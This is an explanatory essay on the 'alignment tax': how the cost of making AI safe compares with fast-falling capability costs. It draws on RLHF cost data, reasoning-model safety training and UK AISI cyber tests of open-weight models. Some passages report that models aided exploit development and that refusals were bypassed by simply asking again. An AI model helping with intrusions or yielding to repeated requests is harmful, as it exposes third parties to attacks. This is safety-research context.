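# Whether the cost of AI safety falls as fast as the cost of AI capability

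## What does it cost to make AI safe, and why does it matter how fast that cost falls?

A company that trains a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, pays for chips, electricity, data and engineers until the model can write, program and reason. If the company also wants a model that does not deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, it has to train the model further, test it, and often run other software that checks what people ask. The *safety tax* is the extra cost of making or running an AI system safely, compared with the same system without the safety measures. Many writers call it the *alignment tax*, after the field's word for getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. The tax includes money, delays, and products that work less well.

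Capability, meanwhile, gets cheaper, and small firms can afford performance that only a few rich companies could afford a year or two earlier. If the cost of safety falls equally fast, those firms can afford the same precautions too. If it falls more slowly, the precautions take a growing share of a shrinking budget, and at some point they cost more than the model itself.

### Where the idea comes from

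The idea began as an argument about time. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, compared two hypothetical projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He based this on other kinds of engineering. Rockets would cost far less if explosions were acceptable, and certain NASA software is almost free of bugs but costs about a hundred times the usual amount per line. These analogies make it plausible that safety could add a lot to the cost of a system that nobody can fully test before using it, but they don't provide a figure for any actual model.

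In a 2020 talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. People can pay it by persuading a company to bear the extra cost, or by getting several companies or governments to bear it together so that none of them loses out. Researchers can reduce it by making existing AI methods easier to align or by advancing methods that already are. Two contributors to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, who write as markovial and Dakara, expect the tax to lie between two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With a maximal tax, aligning the system removes all its usefulness, leaving a choice between an unsafe system and none.

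A tax can also be prohibitive when people pay it in lost benefits rather than money. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of a rule that nobody may build anything better than the AI of 2010. The rule would work if people followed it, because those systems could not cause a catastrophe, but people would not follow it because they would be giving up too much.

### Lost performance, development expense, delay

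In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, divided the alignment tax by the form it takes for a developer.

A *performance tax* is the drop in a model's performance after alignment. When OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, an early model, to follow instructions, its scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. Some technical papers use "alignment tax" for this loss alone. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, defines it as Φ(before) − Φ(after), where Φ is the model's score on a general set of tests.

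Leike prefers to measure the loss in computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computation per answer to match the old performance, the tax is T%. If a developer has to generate two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If the developer needs the best of four answers on a tenth of all tasks, the three extra answers make the tax 30% (Leike puts it at 40%, which counts the original answer as well). The tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

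A *development tax* covers researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who write and rate example answers. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He added that most of this expense did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times smaller would have taken about the same effort. If the expense stays the same while the model becomes ten times cheaper to develop, a tax of 5–20% becomes one of 50–200%.

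The *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a trained model and having one that is fit to release. For GPT-3 it was about nine months. By December 2022 OpenAI could prepare a model for release in about three months, since it could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect such savings to continue automatically, because once models do work that people struggle to check, developers need new methods and the old pipeline no longer helps.

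This matters to companies because customers can easily switch models, and Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be too much in such a market. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, although the products also differed in other ways. Complexity also discourages developers. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it fits into their existing training process and does little damage to general ability.

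### Costs that come once and costs that come back

How fast the safety tax can fall depends on whether a problem can be solved once or keeps returning. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) gives an example of each. Once engineers had worked out error-correcting codes, which repair garbled signals, they could keep using them at little cost. Computer security needs continual work because each change in the underlying systems opens new ways in. Cotton-Barratt draws the safety investment a technology needs as a curve that rises with the technology's power. The curve flattens for a problem with a clean solution and keeps climbing for an ongoing one. He thinks most real cases mix the two, with the tax peaking while people are still doing the research and then settling at a lower, permanent level. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most. A requirement that never exceeds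 0.1% of capability spending would be fairly easy to meet, while one that reached a thousand times capability spending would take extraordinary coordination.

Making AI safe involves three kinds of cost. Research into a method is a one-time expense, and once its developer publishes the method, others can copy it for very little. Each developer then pays to apply the method to each model, which means collecting examples, running the extra training and testing the result. Running costs recur with every question a user asks, for example when a *classifier*, a separate and usually smaller model, checks requests and answers for harmful content.

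Developers can keep running costs down by concentrating safety spending on the riskiest actions. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that safety measures making the riskiest 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive add only about 10% to the total cost. Companies already do something similar when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else file a request. The approach depends on knowing beforehand which actions are the riskiest, because an action wrongly judged harmless gets none of the expensive safety measures.

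Leike worked through a related case, in which AI systems do the alignment research themselves. If the research for a new generation of models would otherwise cost 1% of that generation's development budget, and doing it with safe AI systems makes it eleven times as expensive (a tax of 1,000%), it still costs only 11% of the budget. A very high tax on a small activity can therefore be affordable, provided the tax does not compound from each generation to the next.

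### Three families of measures

Developers and others have three broad ways to make AI safer, and their costs behave differently.

*Safety training* changes the model itself so that it follows its developer's intent and refuses dangerous requests. Most of its cost is research and work done on each model. The effects stay in every copy of the model unless someone removes them with further training.

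*Safeguards against misuse* keep people from using a model for harm. Some overlap with safety training, which teaches models to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as classifiers, limits on who may have access, and staff who look into suspicious accounts. These work for a *hosted model*, one that people reach through a company's servers, because the company sees the requests and can block them. They do much less for an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run and change. Developers now usually combine measures in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the others still apply if one fails. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this as the strategy that companies are adopting.

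*Defences in the outside world* reduce the damage from the dangerous uses of AI that get past other safeguards. Examples include better-patched software and a health system that detects outbreaks early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups such efforts under "societal resilience" and finds them uneven and largely untested. They matter more as capability gets cheaper, because rules for a handful of large developers become less effective when many others can train a risky system. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a scenario in which the number of people able to do so grows until it may include private individuals.

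A developer pays for safety training and classifiers and can weigh those costs against its revenue, but hospitals, banks, software maintainers and governments pay for these defences, whether or not they wanted the model. A tax that looks low in the developer's accounts may therefore be high for everyone else.

### Yesterday's model and today's best one

"The cost of safety" can mean the cost of protecting a model of fixed capability, such as one that matches the best model of two years ago. It can also mean the cost of protecting a *frontier model*, one of the most capable at a given date, and that level of capability keeps rising.

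Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of better chips and algorithms. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders can do things nobody has done before. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first among a few large developers and spread afterwards. Safety has to be affordable both for the large developers who first face a problem and for the many small ones who face it later.

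Suppose a model costs $100m to train and its safety work costs $5m, a safety tax of 5%. Suppose also that capability gets 7 times cheaper each year. (This is within the range of 5 to 10 in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, but that range covers what users pay to reach a given capability, so applying it to training is a simplification.) After two years the same model costs about $2m to train. If the safety work still costs $5m, the tax is about 250%. If safety has become cheaper at the same rate, it costs about $100,000 and the tax is still 5%.

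The general rule is short:

tax after *t* years = initial tax × (*c* / *s*)^*t*

If capability gets *c* times cheaper each year and safety gets *s* times cheaper, the tax changes by a factor of *c*/*s* each year. Even if the price of safety work halves every year, the tax in the example rises to about 60% in two years. Sharing research can lower the tax for other developers. If $4m of the original $5m went on research that the developer then published, a follower would pay only the remaining $1m. That would be a tax of 50% after two years, even if none of the safety work had become cheaper.

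Over the same two years, the tax at the frontier can change quite differently. Suppose the original developer now spends $1bn on a new model with new dangers and needs $150m to make it safe. Its tax has tripled to 15%, while the tax on a copy of the old model may have stayed at 5%. If making the new model safe takes only $20m, the frontier tax has instead fallen to 2%, but a small firm that wants to protect a $2m copy of the old model may still face a tax of 250%.

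*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort needed to hold a model to a fixed safety target as *a* × *N*^α, where *N* is the model's size or capability and α varies by type of risk. Suppose safety takes 5% of the budget, and the model and the budget both grow a hundredfold. If α is 0.5, the safety effort grows tenfold and its share of the budget falls to 0.5%. If α is 1.5, the effort grows a thousandfold and its share rises to 50%. Canale measured open models of up to 72 billion parameters and makes no claim about which case holds at the frontier.

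### Cheap default or costly option

In one possible future, safety is a *cheap default*: its cost falls at least as fast as that of capability, safety methods spread along with the models, and getting an unsafe system takes deliberate effort. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues for expecting this because competition to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. One such tool is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model in realistic situations and tries to elicit deception or sabotage. A separate model then scores the result, which gives developers a number to improve, much as they have for capability. Rinehart leaves open whether this can keep pace with much more capable systems.

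In the other future, safety is a *costly option*. Its cost falls more slowly than the cost of capability, each new developer has to decide whether to pay for it, and those who don't can sell a cheaper product. Which future we get may differ across the three families. Training a small model to behave well could become nearly free while protecting hospitals from people who misuse it stays expensive. Even if the tax is low, developers may not pay it.

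Both futures matter because they affect the chance of catastrophe, which builds up over time. The usual measure is the *hazard*, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month, which amounts to about 11% over a year. The total is slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it did not happen in an earlier one. In Gan's model, an illustrative scenario with assumed numbers, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later, more capable system. That benefit assumes that the developers of those systems use the knowledge, and a developer with $2m to spend may not have the additional $5m needed to use it.

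## How fast does a given AI capability get cheaper and spread?

Changes in the safety tax depend partly on *c*, the factor by which a capability gets cheaper each year. Estimates of *c* range from less than 2 to about 60, partly because researchers have priced different things.

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, chunks of a few letters or a short word, and companies charge by the million tokens. Completing a task costs the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. The developer pays separately for training, before anyone can use the model.

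Each price affects safety differently. The token price determines what a company pays to have a classifier read every request. The task price determines what a criminal pays to have a model look for a way into a network. The training price determines how many organisations can build their own model, and how large the cost of safety work is by comparison.

According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, which cites Stanford University's AI Index, the price of a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of over 280 times. But many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token halves but the model writes ten times as many tokens, the answer costs five times as much.

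### The price of a finished task

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the cost of running whole tests. It uses three: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real software. The paper multiplies the number of tokens each model used, as published by the research institute Epoch AI, by the lowest price available at the time, taken from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. It then drops every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and estimates how fast the price of a given score fell among the rest.

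The price fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on the mathematics test and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, which the paper summarises as 5 to 10. The estimates are rough. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 2.4 to 11.5. For SWE-bench Verified, with only 13 data points, it runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen. Putting the poor-value models back in lowers the three rates to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

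The prices of open-weight models help show how much of the fall came from better methods. Any provider can offer the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. These models became about 4.6 times cheaper a year on the two tests with enough data. Part of that came from cheaper chips, which lower the cost of a fixed amount of computation by about 30% a year. The rest, a fall of about 3 times a year, came from better algorithms. Algorithms here include better training data and *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of running a classifier as much as the cost of running the model it protects, so that part of the fall doesn't change the safety tax.

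The price of high scores also fell faster than the price of low ones. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest band of scores, compared with 1.7 for the lowest.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing a task was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman's report used data from 2023 onwards on five tests of mathematics, science and game skills. For each score, they tracked the cheapest model able to reach it, taking into account the number of tokens it used. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article about the report on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, gives the fall as about 47% a quarter. For comparison, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year between 1940 and 2001, and that of DNA sequencing by about 1.8 a year between 2001 and 2025.

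The cost of a given AI capability can fall steeply. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for lucky guesses, at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004 a question, which Epoch calculates as a 725-fold drop in cost.

The price of a capability falls fastest when the capability is new. Averaged over the five tests, the price of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would cut the price by a factor of about 75 and just under 5, respectively. The pattern was clear in three of the five tests. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman suspect the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive, though they did not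 test this. If they are right, some of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins, and the cost of producing the answer fell less than its price.

Emberson and Roodman caution against treating their figures as exact. Developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and a good score doesn't guarantee useful work. Customers also don't switch to the cheapest model every few weeks, so they save less than the series implies. Even so, Emberson and Roodman consider it indisputable that the price has fallen very fast.

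### What the whole market charges

Prices across the whole market seem to fall much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price of a token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%) between January 2025 and July 2026, or by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year. The estimate combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 test scores.

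Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and these prices fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement in capability for the price came from new models that sold at about the same price as weaker ones. It therefore came in jumps, with half of it in February and September 2025. Zhu found no fall in the price of a given capability from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty interval is wide enough to allow a modest one.

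Zhu's estimate of 1.7 times a year is hard to reconcile with Epoch's 13. Zhu's figure describes prices across the market, while Epoch assumes a customer who always finds the best deal. That can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability and found a fall of only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Zhu's data also start later and use different capability levels. A newer model may also need far fewer tokens to reach an old score, and a price per token misses that saving. Zhu's estimate depends heavily on how one measures capability, ranging from 29% to 59% a year across six reasonable combinations of methods and tests.

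Zhu also tried to price finished tasks. The August 2026 version of the paper reported a result, but the November version withdrew it because the data could not establish it. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Two of the three ways of calculating the price per task showed a rise and one showed a fall, and all the intervals included no change. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set Epoch's lowest prices, so they don't contradict the estimate of 13 times a year.

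The lowest price for a known level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, which seems to be the best-supported range. Users who stay with one model see hardly any fall in price. Malicious users have a strong incentive to switch to cheaper models, so the faster rates matter more for misuse.

### The bill for the best model

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, though only a handful of models have held each record. This can happen even while prices fall. In their example, if running a model becomes ten times cheaper but the next 1% of performance takes a hundred times as much computation, a new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. On the other two tests, holding cost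 constant made much less difference.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers the reassuring explanation that bills are rising because models now take on longer tasks. On the longest tasks that the best models can complete half the time, they cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that share has not grown. This explanation fits companies that give models bigger jobs, but it explains less of what Gundlach and colleagues found, because their tests contain the same questions every year. The extra money in those tests went on larger models and longer reasoning.

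The cost of training the best models has also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to separate Epoch research cited in the Hindustan Times article. A frontier developer could therefore increase its safety spending 3.5-fold a year without raising its safety tax, as long as the safety work is in proportion to training.

### The price of training

Pilz and colleagues break the price of training into two conversions. Money buys computation, and computation buys performance:

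performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get better, while *f*ₐ converts those operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better, so the gains multiply. Up to the early 2020s, the computation that a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. In image recognition, the computation needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these gains make training to a fixed accuracy about 3.6 times cheaper each year.

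Older examples fit this fairly well. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6m to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

Estimates for recent language models are much further apart. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts the gain from better training techniques and data at 3 times a year. Higher estimates come from measuring the yearly fall in the smallest amount of computation that has produced each level of performance. For models from 2023 to 2025, this *catch-up* rate is 16 times a year using the median across levels, and about 60 times using a weighted average.

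We can expect a follower to catch up quickly because it knows that the goal is possible, can often read about the methods, and may be able to distil the pioneer's model. But the catch-up figure is uncertain. The rate ranges from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year across levels of performance, and dropping two doubtful models lowers the weighted average from roughly 60 to 44. Later models may also have had more training on the tests themselves. Some need less training because they reason for longer when they answer, which moves part of the cost from the developer to the user. For a follower, 3 times a year is probably too low and 60 too high.

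If the cost of training a model falls by a factor of *c* every year, it falls 1,000-fold in log(1,000)/log(*c*) years. The table applies this to a training run that costs $100m today.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years to reach $10m | Years to reach $1m | Years to reach $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 7 times | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

At the catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year, the capability's cost would fall to $100,000 in about 2.5 to 1.7 years. A university department or a small company could pay that much. If the safety work originally cost $5m, it would have to cost $5,000 by then for the tax to stay at 5%.

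These dates don't account for the money that developers spend before the final training run. Epoch reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments. A follower who copies a known recipe can skip many of them, so the full cost of reaching a capability probably falls faster than the cost of the run itself. However, the rate may not stay constant for six years. In Epoch's figures for finished tasks, the cost falls more slowly as a capability ages.

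### How a capability reaches other people

Cheaper training helps both small developers (the access effect) and big spenders (the performance effect), so Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to keep their advantage even as older capabilities spread. They note an exception where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by improving them, and everyone else catches up. Some dangerous abilities may also have a ceiling. An attacker whose model can already reliably break into a particular kind of system has little use for a better one.

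The access effect concerns people who train their own models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can skip the cost of training and pay only to run it. Epoch found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures of performance. Even if training gets ten times cheaper each year, reproducing a $100m model still costs $10m after one year. By then, on Epoch's figures, someone at home can download a model that scores as well on those measures.

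Test scores may overstate small models' abilities, so it helps to look at a specific dangerous skill, such as hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

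AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The tasks had four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier on hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders.

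Together, the tests put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. That leaves defenders a short adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI thinks its tests may slightly underestimate the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

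The open models were also cheaper at the developers' advertised prices. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. That difference would hardly matter to an attacker with one target, but over 10,000 such tasks it cuts the bill from $125,000 to $2,800, which makes attacks on many small targets more practical. These costs are for tasks that both models can manage, and a weaker model may waste far more tokens on harder ones.

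A 100-million-token run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Every run had the same token allowance, so the differences in cost mostly reflect token prices. DeepSeek's run was about 70 times cheaper than Opus 4.5's, but it also got less far in the attack.

The lag of 4 to 7 months applies to abilities that open models have already matched. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says it cannot predict from its results how soon open models will follow. Kimi K3 is an early indication. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026, planning to publish the weights later that month. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart,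 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. It beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and it helped develop exploits without refusing.

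## Has it become cheaper to train a model to behave as intended?

Developers first teach a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that the resulting *base model* treats an instruction as text to complete instead of following it. If someone types "List three causes of the First World War", it might add two more exam questions. The model also repeats the errors and abuse in its training text. Developers correct both problems with further training. They rarely separate the part that makes the model safe from the part that makes it useful, so it is hard to say what safety training alone costs.

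### How the training works and where the money goes

The usual way to train a model to behave as intended is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

The first step uses demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained the model to imitate those answers. The set had about 13,000 prompts, and most of the expense is wages.

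Imitation shows a model how to answer but not which of two decent answers is better. So in the second step, contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores any answer by predicting how much the contractors would like it. Wages are also most of the cost of this step, and saving on them lowers quality. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, although contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

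The third step is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels for this step. The expense comes from computation, because the model has to keep writing answers during training. This step can also damage abilities the model learned in pretraining.

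Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT added only about 1.8% to the computing used in pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. Imitating the demonstrations took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60. Leike's guess that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 is higher because it includes the pay of researchers and contractors, which doesn't fall when chips improve.

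Developers have found ways to reduce both the labour and the computation. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, in which another model, usually one that has already had safety training, compares the answers according to written principles. This reduces the work for human labellers. Other methods learn from a fixed set of answers instead of generating new ones during training. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), such methods took 65 GPU-hours on 100,000 samples, while the algorithm that OpenAI had used took 730. According to the paper, its version of the slower algorithm was not fully optimised.

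These savings come from replacing one method with another. They don't give a yearly rate to compare with that of capability, which gets 5 to 13 times cheaper each year. Finding such a rate would require measuring the cost of meeting the same safety target at several dates, and none of the experiments in this section does that.

### Early tests: small models lost ability, large ones didn't

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured how much performance, if any, models lost under a very simple alignment method. They put a 4,600-word prompt in front of every request. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models in a range of sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, with and without the prompt.

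On two tests of writing Python code, the small models did much worse with the prompt, which seemed to confuse them. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better with it. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt slightly lowered the accuracy of models of every size.

Askell and colleagues also tried *context distillation*, which avoids the running cost of such a long prompt by training a model once to respond as if the prompt were there. Contractors who compared the two versions preferred the prompted one only about 53% of the time. But Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still be costly.

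A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested RLHF itself at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to provoke it into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so that the developers could train the model against such answers.

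Small models again did worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF, a loss the paper calls a "severe" alignment tax. The 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on questions without worked examples and did as well as before on questions with them. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models that had already been given extra training on code. Bai and colleagues noted that researchers who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about alignment.

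Anthropic's results suggest that larger models lose less performance when trained to behave as intended, but this helps large developers first. A small firm with a small model may have lost more performance, at least with the models of 2022. Developers also still had to pay for labour. Anthropic retrained its models about once a week on fresh human feedback, which improved them noticeably but required a steady supply of crowdworkers.

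### The price of safety in reasoning models

The problem returned with models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples, five times over. They tried two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed thought precedes each refusal, and SafeChain, which has long chains of reasoning. They measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

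| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and much less safe. Safety training with DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training. Safety training with SafeChain preserved most of its reasoning ability but only halved the harmful answers.

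The training itself cost almost nothing. It took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight H200 chips, or about two GPU-hours at most. But DirectRefusal also halved the model's accuracy, a loss that doesn't appear in the computing bill.

Two other reasoning models gave less regular results. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost only one percentage point on GPQA, the science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written. LIMO32B lost eight points on GPQA and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so safety training can reduce a model's capability without making it safer.

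The experiment probably overstates how much reasoning ability a careful developer's model would lose. Its training examples were all harmful questions, with no ordinary problems to help maintain the model's reasoning. One of the three tests, the AIME, has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 13% amounts to eight questions. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests. DeepSeek also described a late stage of R1's training that aimed to improve harmlessness and reasoning together, which Huang and colleagues left out of their simplified version.

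Researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one group got a better trade-off by using safety examples with shorter reasoning, and another froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning while it trained the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods it reviewed reduced the loss but left a slight one. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) teaches a model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Its stated aim is to improve safety without reducing general ability.

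### Which part of the loss can disappear

Researchers usually measure the performance tax after training, by comparing test scores. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) tries to derive it from the way a model stores information. A model represents text as a long list of *d* numbers, which can be pictured as a point in *d*-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in this space. Safety training moves the point by at most *B*, because developers don't want to change the model too much.

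If *α* is the angle between the safety direction and one capability direction, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is:

safety gain = (capability change) × cos *α* + sin *α* × √(*B*² − (capability change)²)

Suppose the angle between the safety and capability directions is 120°, so they partly conflict. Moving as far as possible towards safety gives a safety gain of *B* and a capability loss of 0.5*B*. A developer who accepts no capability loss can still get a safety gain of 0.87*B*, which is 13% less. That small difference may be why careful methods often do so much better than crude ones.

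Young defines the tax rate, *τ*, as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of capabilities. For one capability this is cos² *α*, or 0.25 in the example. Because squaring removes the sign, an angle of 60° also gives 0.25, although at 60° moving towards safety *improves* the capability. Young describes a rate of 1 as the case in which any safety gain reduces capability. By the equation above, that is true only if the directions are opposite. If they coincide, safety and capability rise together. The rate measures how strongly the two are linked, but a developer also needs to know whether a safety gain raises or lowers capability.

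The result that bears most on future costs concerns larger models. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap slightly. More dimensions leave more room. Young therefore splits the tax rate into two parts:

*τ* ≈ *τ*₀ + *m*′/*d*

Here *τ*₀ is the irreducible part, which comes from real connections between safety and certain capabilities, and *m*′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only because the model lacks room to keep them separate. With 100 such capabilities, the second part is 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. But if *m*′ grows as fast as *d*, which could happen if larger models keep acquiring new abilities, the second part doesn't shrink.

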